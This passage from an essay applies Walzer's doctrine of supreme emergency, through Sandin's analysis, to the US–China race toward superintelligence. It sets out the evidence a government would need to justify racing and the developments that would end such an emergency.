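Sandin's cases also allow opponents of the race to plead an emergency. If uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, that danger meets Walzer's test of severity more easily than a Chinese victory does, even though nobody intends it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. To meet the same conditions as the racers, he would need good evidence that the data centre was about to produce something catastrophic, and that neither talks nor sabotage would stop it, before risking a war between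 nuclear powers.

Sandin notes that Walzer also sets a limit: a community may do what is necessary to save itself only if this won't cause an even worse disaster. Walzer's example of a worse disaster is the destruction of humanity. Sandin asks how anyone could be sure of meeting that condition in the confusion of an emergency. A government that races to build superintelligence because it fears conquest would have to be very sure that racing won't cause such a disaster.

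### Facts that would begin or end the emergency

To plead supreme emergency credibly, a government would need evidence that a particular rival was close to a decisive advantage and had the chips, data centres and automated research to reach it. It would also need evidence that the rival meant to use that advantage for conquest or something worse, because being ahead is not wrong in itself. The government must already have offered a verifiable agreement on reasonable terms, and the rival must have refused it or cheated. The government must also have found that export controls and the threat of sabotage were failing.

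The government would also have to show that its own system was safe enough that building it would reduce the total danger. Of all the conditions, a racing government is least likely to meet this one, because the tests take time. People outside the project should check the government's estimate of the risk, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would be useful for this. The government should also say in advance what level of risk would make it stop. By these standards, the United States did not face a supreme emergency at the end of 2026. It was ahead in models and chips, it had not exhausted the alternatives, and some of its leading researchers said they did not yet know how to control what they were building.

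If such an emergency did arise, several things could end it. Inspectors might confirm that the rival had stopped, or the rival might fall too far behind to catch up. Tests might also show that the builder's own system was more dangerous than anyone had thought, and racing would then lose its justification even if the rival were as threatening as ever. The government would have to tell the people doing the work when any of this happened, which the army did not do at Los Alamos in late 1944.

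Such an end point may be hard to find in the present competition. Anthropic says that calling it a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. That probably describes relations between two great powers accurately. But if there is no finish line, a government that justifies dangerous work by the need to stay ahead will have the same justification every year, as nuclear powers do in Walzer's permanent emergency.
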